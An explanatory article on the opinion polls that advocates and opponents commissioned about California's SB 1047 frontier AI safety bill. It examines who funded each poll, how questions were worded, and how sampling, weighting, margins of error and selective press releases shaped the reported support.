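# Opinion polls commissioned by advocates on frontier AI safety bills

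## SB 1047 and the groups that polled on it

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 proposal to regulate frontier models, the AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The legislature passed it in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Before the veto, organisations with a stake in the bill published opinion polls on it. Supporters reported large majorities in favour, while the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey in which more people opposed the bill than backed it. In commissioned polls like these, a group that wants a particular outcome pays for or runs the survey, then chooses whether to publish it. Advocates have since polled in the same way on New York's RAISE Act, a Massachusetts proposal and bills in Congress.

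### What the bill would have required

The bill's author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed it at the few developers who could afford the largest models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the final text, which covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that computing cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered developers who fine-tuned such a model, meaning they trained it further, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

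The bill listed extreme harms: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons used to cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and crimes on that scale committed by a model acting with little human oversight.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a full shutdown. The public and the Attorney General would each get a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would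 check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and could not retaliate against employees who reported violations. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that developers would have written the details of their own protocols within these requirements.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent risk to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

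The bill that respondents were asked about in July differed somewhat from the one the governor considered in September. The version analysed in April in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had no cost threshold, only a test of computing power or equivalent performance. It also required developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury and created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. By the final vote, amendments had added a cost threshold, removed the penalty of perjury, and replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

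The main dates in 2024, with the fieldwork of three of the polls, run as follows:

- **7 February:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee hears it.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- **9 July:** The AI Policy Institute surveys 1,000 Californians.
- **9–12 August:** The polling firm Bold Decision surveys 1,005 likely voters. The Chamber of Commerce later promotes the result.
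- **15 August:** Wiener amends the bill.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes it, 48 to 16.
- **29 August:** The Senate accepts the amended version, 30 to 9.
- **13–14 September:** The AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, survey 1,018 likely voters with questions they wrote together (the joint poll).
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes the bill, one day before the deadline.

### Who polled, who sponsored and who paid

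The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank founded by Daniel Colson, who previously co-founded the financial technology company Reserve. Longterm Wiki (2026) dates its launch to August 2023. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI's release on the joint poll, describes the institute's mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI and helping to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. A pollster that wants to both measure and shape opinion has a reason to prefer some wordings to others. This doesn't prove that AIPI acted on that reason, but it means the questions need to be read along with the percentages. AIPI's current website presents it as an independent research organisation. Colson separately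 runs a lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network.

AIPI's largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's grant list shows two Tallinn grants to AIPI in 2024, of $300,000 and $142,000, and one of $1,635,000 in 2025. All three are for general support, so none is tied to a particular poll. The list gives only the year of each grant, so the 2024 money may have arrived before or after the SB 1047 surveys. It shows no grant to AIPI in 2023, and it is unclear who paid for AIPI's launch.

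According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators estimated the value of funding each applicant in the 2025 round, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. In a 2026 appeal for donations, AIPI put its charitable spending for 2025 at $1.12 million, less than that one grant. It planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026, about a quarter of it on polling, research and events.

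In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it and helps to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. KQED describes the first as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth-led advocacy group. Economic Security California Action approached the bill out of concern about corporate power. In a California Senate press release, its director, Teri Olle, called it "long past due" to hold large technology companies accountable.

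Tallinn also funded two of these sponsors, giving about $2.6 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024 and $50,000 to Encode Justice. AIPI was not a sponsor, and a shared donor does not establish that the groups planned their polls together, but it does mean that AIPI was not a disinterested outsider to the campaign for the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, opposed the bill. In a September 2024 press release, CalChamber (2024) called itself the state's largest broad-based business advocate to government and said its members account for a quarter of private-sector jobs. After the veto, its president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked Newsom in a statement from CalChamber (2024) and said the bill would have stifled innovation in AI. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association with a similar name,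 also lists CalChamber among the bill's opponents.

The industry was split on the bill. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Kohler (2024) counted Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, while Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after winning some amendments. Researchers were divided too. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. The joint poll later included some of these names.

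### From the wording to the press release

Few voters will have read a bill like SB 1047, so a pollster has to summarise it before asking for an opinion, and the client who commissioned the poll usually has a say in the summary. The opening question of AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, gave the supporters' case and then the opponents', and asked for a view. The Bold Decision poll told respondents about a new state agency, fines on small startups that could reach tens of millions of dollars, and companies that might leave the state. It gave them no argument in favour of the bill before they answered.

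The Bold Decision question is a message test, meaning that it measures how people answer after hearing chosen arguments. Campaigns reasonably use message tests to learn which arguments work, but the results are misleading when presented as what voters already think. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the memo on the August poll, did include the condition that respondents had been "presented information", but a headline can easily omit it.

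A push poll, in the strict sense, is a mass of calls that spread a negative message under the guise of a survey. A campaign might telephone 50,000 households to ask whether they would still support a senator who "wants to let bureaucrats close startups", and throw the answers away. Critics sometimes use the term for any loaded survey, but none of the three polls in the timeline was a push poll in the strict sense, since the pollsters questioned only about a thousand people for each and reported the answers.

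AIPI used opt-in web panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take online surveys, perhaps for small rewards. Such panels are cheap and quick (AIPI completed the July fieldwork in a day), but people who would never join one cannot be selected, whereas a random sample of, for example, all the state's registered voters gives every voter a known chance of selection.

The people who answer a poll rarely match the population, so the pollster weights the results, counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose graduates make up 40 percent of voters but 60 percent of the sample. Each graduate then counts as 40/60, or about 0.67 of a person, and everyone else as 60/40, or 1.5. If 70 percent of graduates and 50 percent of the others support a bill, the raw figure is 62 percent and the weighted figure is 58 percent. AIPI weighted its July sample by education, gender, race, past voting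 and "survey engagement". Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. If panel members are more worried about technology than other people of the same education and politics, these weights will not remove the difference.

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that reflects chance in sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is

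1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,005 respondents, that gives 3.09 percentage points, which matches the figure in Rosenblatt's memo. AIPI polled 1,000 people in July but reported a margin of 5.2 points. The likely reason is weighting, since more unequal weights make the result depend more on a few heavily counted people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting raises the variance of an estimate. If weighting accounts for all the extra width, AIPI's margin implies a design effect of about 2.8, so its sample provided roughly as much information as a random sample of 355. On the same assumption, the joint poll, with 1,018 respondents and a stated margin of 3.5 points, had a design effect of about 1.3.

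The wider margin therefore does not mean the July poll is worse. Rosenblatt's figure is what the formula gives with no allowance for weights, and the memo's method note does not mention any. For opt-in samples, all of these margins also depend on the weighted panel behaving like a random sample of the electorate.

After a poll, the client can publish the topline (every question with its overall percentages), only the questions it likes, or nothing. AIPI published all fifteen questions from July. If a client ran four identical polls, each with a simple random sample of 1,000 people, and published only the highest result, that result would overstate support by less than two points on average. A client who can also choose among different wordings may be able to raise the result much more.

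AIPI's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, describes the 59 percent who supported the bill in July as "an overwhelming majority". That is generous, since the margin of error puts support between about 54 and 64 percent. The release also refers to the sample as California voters, while the topline describes "California respondents".

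In the Bold Decision poll a month later, support was 28 percent, 31 points lower. Sampling error could plausibly account for a difference of about six points between two polls with these margins. The amendments of 15 August cannot explain the gap either, because both surveys ended before then.

It remains unclear whether either poll, or any of the later ones, measured an opinion that people held before the pollster described the bill to them. Whether the polls influenced legislators and governors is a separate question, since officials can ignore an accurate poll or be swayed by a misleading one. AIPI's stated strategy depends on officials responding to majorities. Yet AIPI conceded in its September release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", meaning that it mattered less to voters and was less likely to affect their vote. A governor risks little by vetoing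 a bill that most voters favour if few of them will remember it at the next election.

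## Polls paid for by supporters of SB 1047

Supporters of AI safety legislation began polling Californians before SB 1047 existed. Senator Wiener introduced SB 294, a statement of intent, in September 2023 and followed it with the full bill, SB 1047, five months later. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a release from his office, SB 294 would have required developers to test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found. It also proposed strong liability for damage from foreseeable risks.

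The AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, surveyed 1,105 Californians about ideas in SB 294 on 25 and 26 October 2023, using a web panel. *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reports that 74 percent wanted companies to have to test and certify powerful models, while 7 percent did not. Holding companies liable for harm had 63 percent support and 14 percent opposition. Support for testing was 76 percent among both Republicans and Democrats. The release gives no figure for support for SB 294 as a whole.

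The release calls preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism "a top priority" for 71 percent of Californians, but the figure is the percentage of match-ups that this goal won against other policy goals, not the percentage of people who put it at the top of their concerns. The poll used a technique called MaxDiff, in which respondents see two goals at a time and pick the one they prefer. The average score has to be about 50 percent however much or little people care about the whole list, so a score of 71 means only that this goal usually beat the alternatives.

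The first poll on SB 1047 itself came in May 2024. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another sponsor, commissioned it. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) covered 800 likely voters, interviewed from 18 to 22 May, the week the Senate passed the bill. The firm drew its sample from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, which is a stronger design than an opt-in panel. It reached people by phone, email and text message, in English or Spanish.

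The question was more one-sided than the sampling. It described a proposal that would require companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems to test them before release. If a test showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. The question mentioned no opposing argument or cost. Seventy-seven percent of respondents supported the proposal, 55 percent strongly. Support rose to 82 percent after respondents heard more about its main provisions.

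The memo doesn't report how many people opposed the proposal, so net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) is unknown. Its summary also overstates one result, saying that the "vast majority" of voters considered state action on AI safety a very high priority. In the poll, 61 percent called it very important, and the figure reaches 86 percent only when it includes those who called it somewhat less important.

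### The July poll, question by question

AIPI first polled on SB 1047 on 9 July. Unlike Binder's question, AIPI's opening question included opponents' arguments that the bill would create red tape, lead companies to leave California, and harm small and open-source developers. In AIPI's topline results, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it, and 22 percent were not sure.

Support was 18 points lower than in the Binder poll, and most of the difference was among Republicans and independents. Democratic support was 71 percent, compared with 82 percent in May, while Republican support was 44 percent, compared with 73. The opponents' arguments may have persuaded mainly people who were already wary of regulation. But the two polls also differed in sampling and in how they reached people, so the gap can't be attributed to the arguments alone.

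The next eight questions each covered one part of the bill, without repeating the arguments. Five parts had 67 to 74 percent support: general safety measures, cybersecurity and testing protocols, liability for catastrophic harm, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the ability to shut a model down in an emergency. Support was lower for requiring cloud computing companies to track who builds AI models (59 percent), a public computing platform for research (54 percent) and the new Frontier Model Division (53 percent). Opposition to these three was only 11 to 13 percent, and about a third of respondents were not sure, which suggests unfamiliarity more than dislike.

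Support was weaker on later questions about what officials should do. Forty-seven percent wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, 15 percent wanted them to vote against it and 38 percent were not sure. Fifty-two percent said Newsom should sign it, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were not sure.

Support fell in the later questions because fewer people gave an opinion, not because opinion swung to the opposition. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 percent supported the bill in the opening question, 76 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it and 79 percent wanted Newsom to sign it. At least 12 percent of the sample backed the bill in the first question but did not say, ten questions later, that their own representatives should vote for it. One would expect this if many people had approved of a description of the bill without forming a firm view of it.

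AIPI, which hoped to put pressure on lawmakers, also asked how a representative's support for SB 1047 would affect respondents' votes. Thirty-eight percent said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it "wouldn't make a difference". Among independents, 56 percent said it wouldn't make a difference. The 38 percent probably overstates the effect on elections, because respondents had just answered twelve questions about the bill and some may have said "more likely" to show that they approved of it. A legislator could still find the result mildly encouraging, because support for the bill attracted more respondents than it put off.

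Respondents also rated the bill's strictness, with 14 percent calling it too aggressive, 60 percent just right and 25 percent not aggressive enough. These figures add up to 99 percent, so there was apparently no "not sure" option. But 38 percent had declined to say how their representatives should vote. Some of them must have rated the bill's strictness without a settled view of the bill, and "just right" is the natural choice for such respondents.

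### What the July release led with

AIPI's press release opens with the 59 to 20 result and the 64 percent support among tech workers. It then gives the popular provisions and the 57 percent who agreed more with supporters' arguments. The share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 52 percent, appears below the list of key findings. The release omits the two 47 percent figures, on legislators' votes and on whether a vote would matter at the next election. It also omits the three least popular provisions and the 44 percent support among Republicans.

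The release also contains clear mistakes. It describes support as "even higher" among independents, at 51 percent, although 51 is lower than 59. It says 73 percent supported testing models for catastrophic capabilities, but the topline gives 67 percent for testing and 73 percent for emergency shutdown. It says 60 percent of tech workers favoured liability, but the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) give 73 percent. The last mistake made the bill look less popular, so carelessness seems a better explanation than a deliberate attempt to inflate the numbers. The omissions all made the bill look more popular, but AIPI published the full results alongside the release, where any reader could have found the missing figures.

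The tech workers deserve a closer look, because their support was an obvious reply to an industry campaign against the bill. Neither the release nor the tables give their number, but it is possible to estimate their share. On the Frontier Model Division, support was 71 percent among tech workers, 51 percent among everyone else and 53 percent overall. For the overall figure to come out at 53, tech workers must have made up about

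(53 − 51) / (71 − 51) = 10 percent

of the weighted sample. Rounding makes this approximate, but other questions give similar answers. That is the equivalent of about 100 people. A simple random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 9 points around the 64 percent, and the design effect of 2.8 implied by AIPI's overall margin would widen it to about 16.

The 6-point difference in support for the bill (64 percent of tech workers against 58 percent of other people) is too small to show that tech workers liked it more. They were no more likely than others to want their representatives to vote for the bill (46 percent against 47), and they were less likely to support mandatory testing (60 percent against 68). The data suggest that tech workers were not strongly opposed, which was useful to supporters. But a California Senate press release from Wiener's office went further, describing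 tech workers as "even more likely" than the general public to support the bill.

Other advocates passed on the same selection of results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, published the poll on 23 July. Its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) leads with the 59 to 20 split and the result for tech workers. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, added that the data confirmed "how little impact" opponents' efforts to discredit such measures had made. Confirming that would take at least two comparable polls, one of them from before the opponents' campaign, but the only earlier poll on SB 1047 asked a different question and found more support.

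### The polls of August and September

AIPI polled 1,000 California voters again on 4 and 5 August, after Anthropic had asked for substantial changes to the bill. In the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, support was 65 percent and opposition 25 percent. The poll also tested possible amendments:

- 55 percent thought the bill should stay as it was, and 23 percent wanted it less strict.
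- 69 percent wanted it to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Only 17 percent preferred Anthropic's approach, which AIPI described as holding companies liable only after a catastrophe.
- 69 percent wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, covering contractors and any safety concern, and 17 percent wanted narrower protection.
- 56 percent would keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16 percent would remove it.
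- 51 percent would not let companies redact their public safety protocols, and 25 percent would.

These leads are large, but few respondents can have considered such details before. In the July results, a third of respondents had no view on the Frontier Model Division even after reading a description of the bill. So the answers are better evidence of a general preference for stricter rules than of a considered opinion on Anthropic's letter.

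Later in August, AIPI published a third survey, which found 70 percent support for the bill, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In the headline, AIPI also reported that voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. In July, AIPI had asked about the ordinary electoral effect instead, and 47 percent said it would make no difference to their vote.

Two more polls came out in September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), a philanthropic network that the sponsors counted among the bill's supporters, worked with BSP Research to survey 902 Latino voters in California by phone and online. Two other foundations funded the work. The poll covered the presidential race, ballot measures, the cost of living and AI. Seventy-five percent of respondents supported SB 1047. That figure comes from a press release by one of the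 bill's sponsors, which gives the question number, but it is not in the foundation's own announcement.

The foundation did announce that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". That is more than double the 38 percent in AIPI's July survey, but the two surveys covered different populations and used different questions. Few people would object to a candidate who wants AI to be safe, whereas AIPI had asked about a particular bill and let respondents answer that it would make no difference. The same Latino voters overwhelmingly named living costs, housing and jobs as the country's top issues.

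For the other September poll, Economic Security Project Action, which calls itself a co-sponsor of the bill, paid YouGov to add two questions to a regular survey of registered voters across the United States. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 1,136 online interviews from 11 to 13 September. On the first question, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure.

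Economic Security Project Action wrote in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that the national results "echo" the 77 percent support that Binder had found in California. YouGov first told respondents that the bill could have national effects, then described it in almost the same words Binder had used. The similar results from a national web panel and a sample from California's voter file are reassuring about sampling. They don't provide an independent check on the wording, because any slant in the description would have affected both polls.

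The 80 percent in the group's headline came from YouGov's second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it and offered no "not sure" option. Compared with the first question, the share in favour rose by 2 points and the share against by 8, so net support fell from 66 points to 60. If nobody else changed sides, four in five of those undecided on the first question chose rejection on the second. The poll was also national, so most respondents could not vote for governor of California.

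YouGov gave more technical detail than the other pollsters. When weights are unequal, the design effect is approximately 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov reported a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a design effect of 1.14 and reproduces its stated margin of error of 3.1 points. By the same formula, AIPI's design effect of 2.8 in July would require a CV of about 1.35, which means AIPI had to adjust its sample much more heavily to make it resemble California.

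The table lists the seven polls by date. Where the pollster reported opposition, it follows support.

| Fieldwork | Paid for by | Pollster | Respondents and mode | Margin (points) | What respondents were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 October 2023 | AIPI and Encode Justice | AIPI and Encode Justice | 1,105 Californians, web panel | ±4.4 | Whether companies should have to test and certify powerful models, as in SB 294 | 74% to 7% |
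| 18–22 May 2024 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters, phone and online | ±3.5 | Support for the proposal, with no opposing argument | 77% |
| 9 July 2024 | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 Californians, web panel | ±5.2 | Support for SB 1047, after arguments from both sides | 59% to 20% |
| 4–5 August 2024 | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 California voters, online | ±4.9 | Support for SB 1047 as then written | 65% to 25% |
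| Late August 2024 | AIPI | AIPI | Californians | ±4.2 | Support for SB 1047, with the same opening description as in July | 70% |
| Released September 2024 | Latino Community Foundation, with money from two other foundations | BSP Research | 902 Latino voters in California, phone and online | ±3.3 | Support for SB 1047 | 75% |
| 11–13 September 2024 | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online | ±3.1 | Support for SB 1047, with no opposing argument; then whether Newsom should sign it | 78% to 12%; sign 80%, reject 20% |

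### Whether support rose

In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, a Guardian article published after the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) counted six statewide polls that "presented pro and con arguments" and showed strong majorities for the bill. Lovely wrote that support "rose over time" and acknowledged that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted all the polls.

Five of the six are clearly the Binder poll, AIPI's three surveys and the joint poll that AIPI ran with Dean Ball in September. The sixth is most likely the Latino Community Foundation's, which was statewide and came from a supporter of the bill, although it covered only Latino voters. It could also be the SB 294 survey, but that concerned an earlier bill. Either way, the description doesn't fit all six, because Binder's main question contained no argument against the proposal.

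Support did not rise across the six polls either. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, a reprint of a Sacramento Bee report, dates the Latino Community Foundation's release to less than two weeks after the legislature sent its AI bills to Newsom, which puts it just before the joint poll. In date order, support was 77, 59, 65, 70, 75 and 62 percent. The claim of a rise depends on the three AIPI surveys in the middle. These are also the most comparable, since one organisation ran them within about seven weeks.

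Those three increases could in principle be chance. To test a change between two polls, one divides it by its standard error:

z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages, and each poll's standard error, SE, is its margin of error divided by 1.96. If opinion had not changed, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. AIPI's margins give standard errors of 2.65 points for July, 2.50 for early August and 2.14 for late August. Chance could explain both the 6-point rise from July to early August, which has a z of about 1.6, and the 5-point rise during August, which has a z of about 1.5. The full rise from 59 to 70 percent has a z of about 3.2, which is too large to dismiss as sampling error if the margins are right.

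Between July and early August, support rose by 6 points and opposition by 5, while the share who were not sure fell from 22 percent to about 10. That fall is the only change between the two polls that is clearly larger than chance, with a z of at least 3.3. Net support hardly moved, from 39 points to 40, and support among people who gave an opinion slipped from 75 percent to 72. So more people took a side, splitting about evenly, but the bill did not gain support from opponents.

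One explanation is that Californians were learning about the bill as the fight over it intensified that summer, and the publicity could have helped both sides. But support for individual provisions also rose by 9 or 10 points in less than a month, from 74 to 83 percent for safety measures and from 73 to 82 percent for emergency shutdown. News coverage seems unlikely to have raised support for such different provisions by nearly the same amount.

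A change in the survey could produce that pattern more easily. AIPI might have altered the answer options, for instance by adding "somewhat support" and "somewhat oppose", which give hesitant people an alternative to "not sure". Or the August sample might have contained more politically engaged people. The answers on keeping the Frontier Model Division leave 28 percent unaccounted for, so AIPI did not drop "not sure" altogether in August. The August release doesn't print the opening question or its answer options, so it is unclear whether either changed.

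The party figures complicate this explanation. Republican support rose from 44 to 57 percent and independent support from 51 to 62, but Democratic support rose only from 71 to 72, even though 19 percent of Democrats had been unsure in July. The new answer options would probably have moved some of those Democrats into support too. But the party samples are small, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

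The late August survey is better evidence of a real increase because it opened with the same description as in July. However, The American Prospect gives only the support figure, so it is unclear whether net support grew or undecided people again split between the two sides. The amendments of 15 August are unlikely to have caused the rise, since the description did not mention them. In the joint poll in mid-September, support was 8 points lower, at 62 percent, but AIPI and Ball had written a new question, so the drop is no better evidence of a change in opinion than the rise before it.

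## The dispute over question wording

Lovely reported that opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the supporters' polls as biased, but did not name any critics. AIPI also named no critics when it acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" in its September release. The more detailed objections to AIPI's wording come mostly from Wikipedia editors. Together, the critics complain that AIPI described the bill's aims but not its drawbacks, portrayed opponents as accusing supporters of fear mongering, tested provisions one by one as if they had no drawbacks, and was not neutral on the bill. Readers can check these complaints against AIPI's published questions.

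### AIPI's questions

In its July poll, AIPI told respondents that SB 1047 would require developers of advanced AI to run safety tests, and would make them liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". AIPI stated this as fact but presented the bill's possible drawbacks only as the opinion of its opponents. The description also made the bill hard to dislike, since few people would excuse a company that caused a catastrophe after neglecting appropriate precautions.

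The complaint is fair about AIPI's description of the bill but not about the question as a whole, which did mention costs. Respondents read the opponents' warnings about red tape, departing companies and small developers before giving their view. The opponents' case came last and was slightly longer than the supporters'. By July 2024, according to AI Political Pulse's newsletter *AI policy flame wars*, Wiener had limited many of the provisions to models that cost more than $100 million to train. AIPI included the worry about small developers without mentioning this limit, which would have helped the bill.

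The "fear mongering" line is harder to defend. AIPI's wording had opponents attack supporters' honesty but gave supporters no comparable remark about opponents. Respondents who dislike such accusations might judge the opponents less favorably, whatever they thought about red tape. AIPI used the line in its opening question in July, and in a question in July and early August about which side had the better arguments.

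Some opponents did talk this way. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, from an opponent's newsletter called From the New World, attributed the bill to the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of "Doomer billionaires". *The Economist* called belief in an AI catastrophe "quasi-religious", according to *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a LessWrong forum post by a supporter of the bill. AIPI didn't invent the charge, but it wasn't the opponents' best argument. The same newsletter quotes Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, who objected that there was little evidence for the bill, that liability for other people's use of a model would hurt open-source development, and that catastrophic risks were a federal responsibility. OpenAI also argued for federal regulation in its letter against the bill. AIPI's July survey covered the worry about open-source developers but not the federal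 argument.

AIPI's separate questions on eight provisions had a different weakness. None mentioned what a provision would cost, though several explained its purpose. For example, respondents could support a public computing platform for "safe AI research and innovation" without being told that taxpayers would fund it. AI Political Pulse, which was sympathetic to the bill, listed public funding for the platform among the questions that deserved debate.

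The liability question was also flawed because it described a stricter rule than the bill did. AIPI's opening question had limited liability to developers who failed to take appropriate precautions. The 70 percent who agreed with the separate liability question were responding to wording that omitted this condition and described developers of large models as liable for catastrophic harms their models caused.

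Pollsters still have good reasons to test provisions separately. Respondents approved of some provisions more than others, and legislators deciding what to amend could use that information. Even Dean Ball, the critic who later worked with AIPI on the joint poll, suggested after the veto that SB 1047 might be split into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, quotes the proposal at length on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

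Treating support for a bill's provisions as support for the bill itself is a mistake. In AIPI's early August survey, four provisions each had 80 to 83 percent support, but only 65 percent of the same respondents supported the bill. Lovely cited the 80 percent figure but not the 65 percent figure when arguing after the veto that SB 1047 was popular.

The remaining complaint is about AIPI itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, has since made a similar argument against a different AI survey. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that Blue Rose Research, the firm behind that survey, wanted to find the messages about AI that most increased support for Democrats, and argues that readers should interpret all of the survey's findings with that aim in mind. The same reasoning would count against both AIPI and CalChamber. A pollster's motive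 is a reason to read the questions closely, but it can't show which questions are slanted or by how much.

AI Political Pulse made the opposite argument in July, defending a poll released by the bill's proponents, presumably the Binder poll, because a "highly reputable research firm" had carried it out. A reputable firm can draw a good sample and still ask a one-sided question, as Binder did. The defence also doesn't apply to AIPI, which ran its own polls.

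AIPI's position is clearest in its August questions about Anthropic's amendments. When it asked whether the bill should be less strict, it attached a reason to each answer, so people who wanted to keep the bill as it was also had to agree that AI called for a safety-first approach. AIPI then summarised Anthropic's alternative as holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. Anthropic's letter to Newsom later that month, as summarised in the LessWrong post, also named transparent safety practices as essential. Respondents choosing between safety standards now and liability after a disaster would not have known that Anthropic wanted any measures in place beforehand. Daniel Colson of AIPI nevertheless called the result an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that technology companies had not influenced.

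### The Chamber of Commerce poll

In CalChamber's August poll, conducted by Bold Decision, 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. CalChamber promoted the result just before the legislature's final votes. According to another article by Lovely, in The American Prospect, CalChamber got the poll into Politico's California newsletter but did not publish the full results until later.

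The full results contain five questions. After two general questions about AI, Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, had respondents read that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The jobs figure is very high for a state with about 18 million payroll jobs. The survey then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent called it very or somewhat important. In the published order, the question on SB 1047 came next, so respondents read about a law that might drive the industry away just after most of them had endorsed California's leadership in AI.

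Bold Decision first told respondents that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill would have created a new state body, which was still the Frontier Model Division when Bold Decision did its interviews. From the New World argued that later amendments eliminated the division "in name only". Newsom's veto message, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the new board as a state entity that would "oversee the development" of large models. The Chamber's wording goes further than Newsom's, since an agency that determines how companies develop models would presumably tell them what to do, whereas SB 1047 would have let developers write the details of their own safety protocols.

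The next claim was that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement orders from "state bureaucrats". This is the most misleading part of the question. SB 1047 covered a developer only if it spent more than $100 million training a model, which The American Prospect noted was above the estimated cost of any known model at the time. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model would come closest to the Chamber's description, but the final text covered such a company only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024), Wiener cited this threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns.

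The size of the fines is easier to defend. Maximum penalties were 10 to 30 percent of a model's computing cost, so fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, but mainly for companies that could spend $100 million or more on computing for a single model.

The penalties also did not depend on orders from officials. The Attorney General would have had to sue over actual or imminent harm. According to The American Prospect, the developer would also have to have ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of industry best practices. These conditions describe the bill after the amendments of 15 August. The version during the Chamber's fieldwork allowed more enforcement before any harm occurred, so the phrase about bureaucrats was somewhat less wrong then, but the claim about small startups was no more accurate.

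Finally, respondents read that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave the state or the country and take jobs with them. Opponents did say this, and AIPI had included the same argument in July. But unlike AIPI, Bold Decision gave respondents no argument on the other side. Supporters could have replied that leaving would achieve little, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Several researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that they didn't believe companies would change their behaviour to avoid the bill, and one called the idea of an exodus "complete nonsense".

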